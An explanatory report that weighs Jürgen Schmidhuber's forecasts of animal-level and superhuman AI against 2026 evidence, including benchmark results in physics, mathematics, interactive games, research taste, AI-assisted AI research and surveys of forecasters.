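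Schmidhuber also sees physical systems as the next step. On September 24, 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that he was joining as chief scientific advisor while keeping his other positions. In Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he said the future of intelligence is not just language but "physical AI powered by World Models". The company said it was developing its first world models and "laying the groundwork" for systems that interact with the physical world. Schmidhuber did not say whether animal-level AI had arrived. The announcement is promotional, so it is poor evidence of what robots can do, but it shows where he thinks much of the remaining work lies.

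### One skill, an average or the whole range

Whether AI has reached the level of a crow depends on how many of the crow's skills it has to match. If outperforming crows at one task is enough, AI reached that level long ago, for example in translation. Schmidhuber did not consider one task enough. In the TEDx talk, he described a superhuman result in image recognition from 2011, but a few minutes later he said that animal-like AI did not exist yet.

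An average is little better, because it depends on which tests go into it. With enough language tests included, any chatbot would score higher than a crow. On the two easiest levels of the Animal-AI tasks, the AIs of 2019 did about as well as the children, but over all ten levels they scored little more than half as much.

Requiring the whole range comes closest to Schmidhuber's "wide variety of problems", but it can be too strict. Half the crows failed to build a compound tool, so most crows would fail a standard that required matching the best crow at everything. Skills also don't always occur together in animals. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, woodpecker finches that use tools did no better than those that don't on physical puzzles without tools. A reasonable standard would be for an AI to do about as well as an ordinary crow on each of the five abilities, without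 having to pass every test.

There is a good case that AI has already met or far exceeded the forecast. The Scientific American description mentions planning, reasoning and splitting up problems, and AI that proves theorems and writes software does all three over a far wider range than any animal. The description does not require a body, and on this view an AI's lack of one is no more a deficiency than a crow's lack of language. If a program counts as a tool, Gemini 4 Argon made its own tool when it wrote code to measure a picture.

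The case that AI has not reached the level of an animal is based on the rest of Schmidhuber's description. He wanted an AI that learns continually and out of curiosity, and in the same essay he contrasted it with systems that "slavishly imitate human teachers". Language models get most of their knowledge from human writing. No AI in the tests above chose its own experiments, as the crows did when they learned which objects were heavy, and the best AI results on physical problems came from judging pictures.

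The case against is stronger, because Schmidhuber's comparison with a crow that uses tools makes little sense if handling objects doesn't count. But it shows only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity and continual learning in these tests, which mostly did not measure them. A fairer test would give a robot the same short pieces and out-of-reach food as the crows, and let it play with the pieces first, without any demonstrations. If the robot built a working tool in about half of its attempts at new versions of the problem, it would match the crows at the task that best fits Schmidhuber's example. On a fair reading of his forecast, the deadline for AI to do this is the end of 2027.

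## Evidence on superhuman AI by the end of 2026

In December 2017, Schmidhuber told The Hindu that he would be "very surprised" if there were no AIs smarter than people "within a few decades". The forecast cannot have failed after only nine years, but it could already have come true. AI's results in mathematics and science in 2026 make that worth checking.

An earlier answer in the same interview helps clarify what he meant. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had recently beaten human champions at the board game Go. Schmidhuber thought this was great, but he called board games "kind of simple" because a network can choose its move from the current position without remembering earlier ones. Beating people in one field would not meet his own goal, which was a single AI that could learn many different things, such as chess and driving a car, and could also learn better ways of learning.

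### Results in mathematics, coding and physics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

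A proof that long could prove something slightly different from the hypothesis, or a bug in the checking software could have let a mistake through. Lean's users ruled out both within a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

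Human readers are further behind. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so Alpöge and Claude together did better on this problem than anyone before them, but this does not show that Claude could have done it alone.

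The proof also led to an impressive piece of coding. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. As Rubinstein reports, it proves the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it. Programmers often have to shorten a program without breaking it, but they can seldom check the result this thoroughly.

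Success at this job doesn't guarantee success at others. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but rated it bad at software engineering.

The physics results are easier to compare with what people can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Each agent was a language model that could search the web and write and run programs. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert in the right specialty about a day or less, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They at first marked several more of the model's answers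 wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that some AIs may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They ran each agent only once, so another run might give a slightly different score. The bigger limitation is that each problem involves applying a known technique to a new case and has an answer that a computer can check.

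GPT-6 Astra has also done well at games that come without instructions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The best AI scored 0.5 percent when the test came out. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

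The test's organisers had expected even successful AIs to need far more exploration than people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used no more actions than people did. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity than the tests built on animal research are, although the games' designers, not the AI, decided what there was to discover.

### Whole projects and the choice of problems

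The same model does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. An agent gets a brief like one a professor might give at the start of a project, then has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicist considered essential.

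Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts, or 27.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 percent, compared with 98 percent on the set calculations. The physicists read 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and found that it seldom failed for lack of knowledge. In 48 percent of the failures, its reasoning was not rigorous enough. For example, it would check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34 percent, it lacked an expert's intuition, such as a sense of which source of error in an experiment mattered most.

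These pass rates may understate the AIs' abilities. The graders wrongly failed nine of the attempts that the physicists reread. More importantly, the agents had ten hours per attempt, while the physicists reported spending an average of about 270 days on each original project. No physicist took the test under the same limit, so a 27 percent pass rate, though low for finished research, could be very high for ten hours' work.

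The physicists had also already found a question worth asking, which is a separate skill. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that agents lack "taste" in problems and, when asked to invent some, dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a similar skill in AI safety research by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Another researcher would agree with them an estimated 77 percent of the time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

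With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the test can't show which model has the best judgment. Because the test measures agreement with the researchers, an AI with better judgment than theirs would also lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement with each other was only 53 percent. The 77 percent figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the researchers felt sure and the two proposals' scores were far apart.

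*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead used the papers that researchers published in 2026 as the standard for more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote after reading the literature up to 2025. Experts rated both without knowing which were which, and the AI proposals fell furthest below the human papers on their chances of success. The proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that everyone else had missed.

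Ordinary office work is also a useful test, since most people use their intelligence for something other than research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

A superhuman result in one field would be evidence of superhuman AI if the ability carried over to other fields. GPT-6 Astra's drop from 98 to 23 percent suggests that it doesn't carry over fully even within physics. Failing one test doesn't rule out superhuman AI, because nobody is good at everything, and an AI could be smarter than people and still have poor taste in safety research. But AI was weak at carrying out whole projects, choosing problems and doing routine work, which make up much of what people use their intelligence for.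 AI was therefore not generally smarter than people by December 2026, though it was better than almost anyone at some of the hardest things people do.

### AI that helps to improve AI

Schmidhuber expected AI to pass human level through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves the way it learns. In 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel asked him how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days. According to *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he answered, "High for the next few decades", mainly because some of his group's own work seemed "almost there". His first example was the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. He may not have meant every answer seriously, since he put the chance of badly made AI wiping people out at "Low for the next few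 months".

In the AI self-improvement of 2026, engineers use one model to help them build the next, without waiting for a proof that a change will help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

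In a passage quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), OpenAI similarly says that, compared with 2024, GPT-6.2 Astra helps its researchers as much as giving each of them an additional, highly capable research engineer would. OpenAI is assessing its own product here, and it describes a very good assistant rather than an AI that runs the research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI could become better than people at AI research and still lack the data it needs to beat them in other fields, and collecting that data may take time however clever the AI is. METR's estimate can't settle this because it covers well-specified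 tasks, the kind AI already does best.

Schmidhuber (2026) sees a further limit. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, he reserves the term "true" self-improvement for an AI whose learning method is a program it can rewrite in any way, inside a framework that keeps only the useful changes. In 1994 he proposed such a system, which has a single life that never restarts and must find changes that let it keep earning reward faster. He considers self-improving software practical now that computing is so much cheaper, but writes that full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

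That is a reasonable condition for indefinite improvement, because even the best program eventually reaches the limits of the chip it runs on. It would also tie improvement to factories and robots, which change more slowly than software. But Schmidhuber's 2017 forecast doesn't depend on meeting that condition, because an AI could become smarter than people on chips that people designed and made, long before any machine could build a better chip by itself.

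### How other forecasters saw it

Respondents to several polls before 2016 estimated when human-level AI would arrive. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, collects the results. The table gives the median dates by which respondents expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI.

| Poll | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
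|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, a 2009 conference on general AI | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Surveys of AI researchers in Bostrom's book | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The researchers in Bostrom's surveys gave a 75 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of human-level AI. Counting from 2040, that means by 2070. This standard is higher than Schmidhuber's "smarter than ourselves", so the two dates are not directly comparable.

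Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2061. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and those answers gave an even chance by 2138. The two questions describe nearly the same AI, yet the answers are 77 years apart. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

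In 2016, "a few decades" was about typical as a forecast of human-level AI and fairly early for AI that is better than people at everything. Schmidhuber's confidence was more unusual. If "a few decades" means three, he would have been very surprised to see no superhuman AI by 2047, whereas the researchers in Bostrom's surveys gave 2075 as the year by which even human-level AI was 90 percent likely.

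Surveys like these are poor evidence of when AI will arrive, though they are good evidence of what researchers believed. Their results depend on who answers as well as on how the questions are worded. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found that people working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, possibly by decades. They may know more, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimistic. A commenter on Kruel's interview suggested another reason, which is that researchers expect their own method to succeed within their careers and give little thought to methods nobody has invented yet. That fits Schmidhuber's 2011 answer, which relied on his own group's work, and he was still saying "a few decades" six years later.

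Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short test of forecasts that span decades, and the next stage could be harder, but these results are evidence against assuming that experts always expect too much of AI.

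By late 2026, some forecasters expected superhuman AI sooner than Schmidhuber's "few decades". According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.
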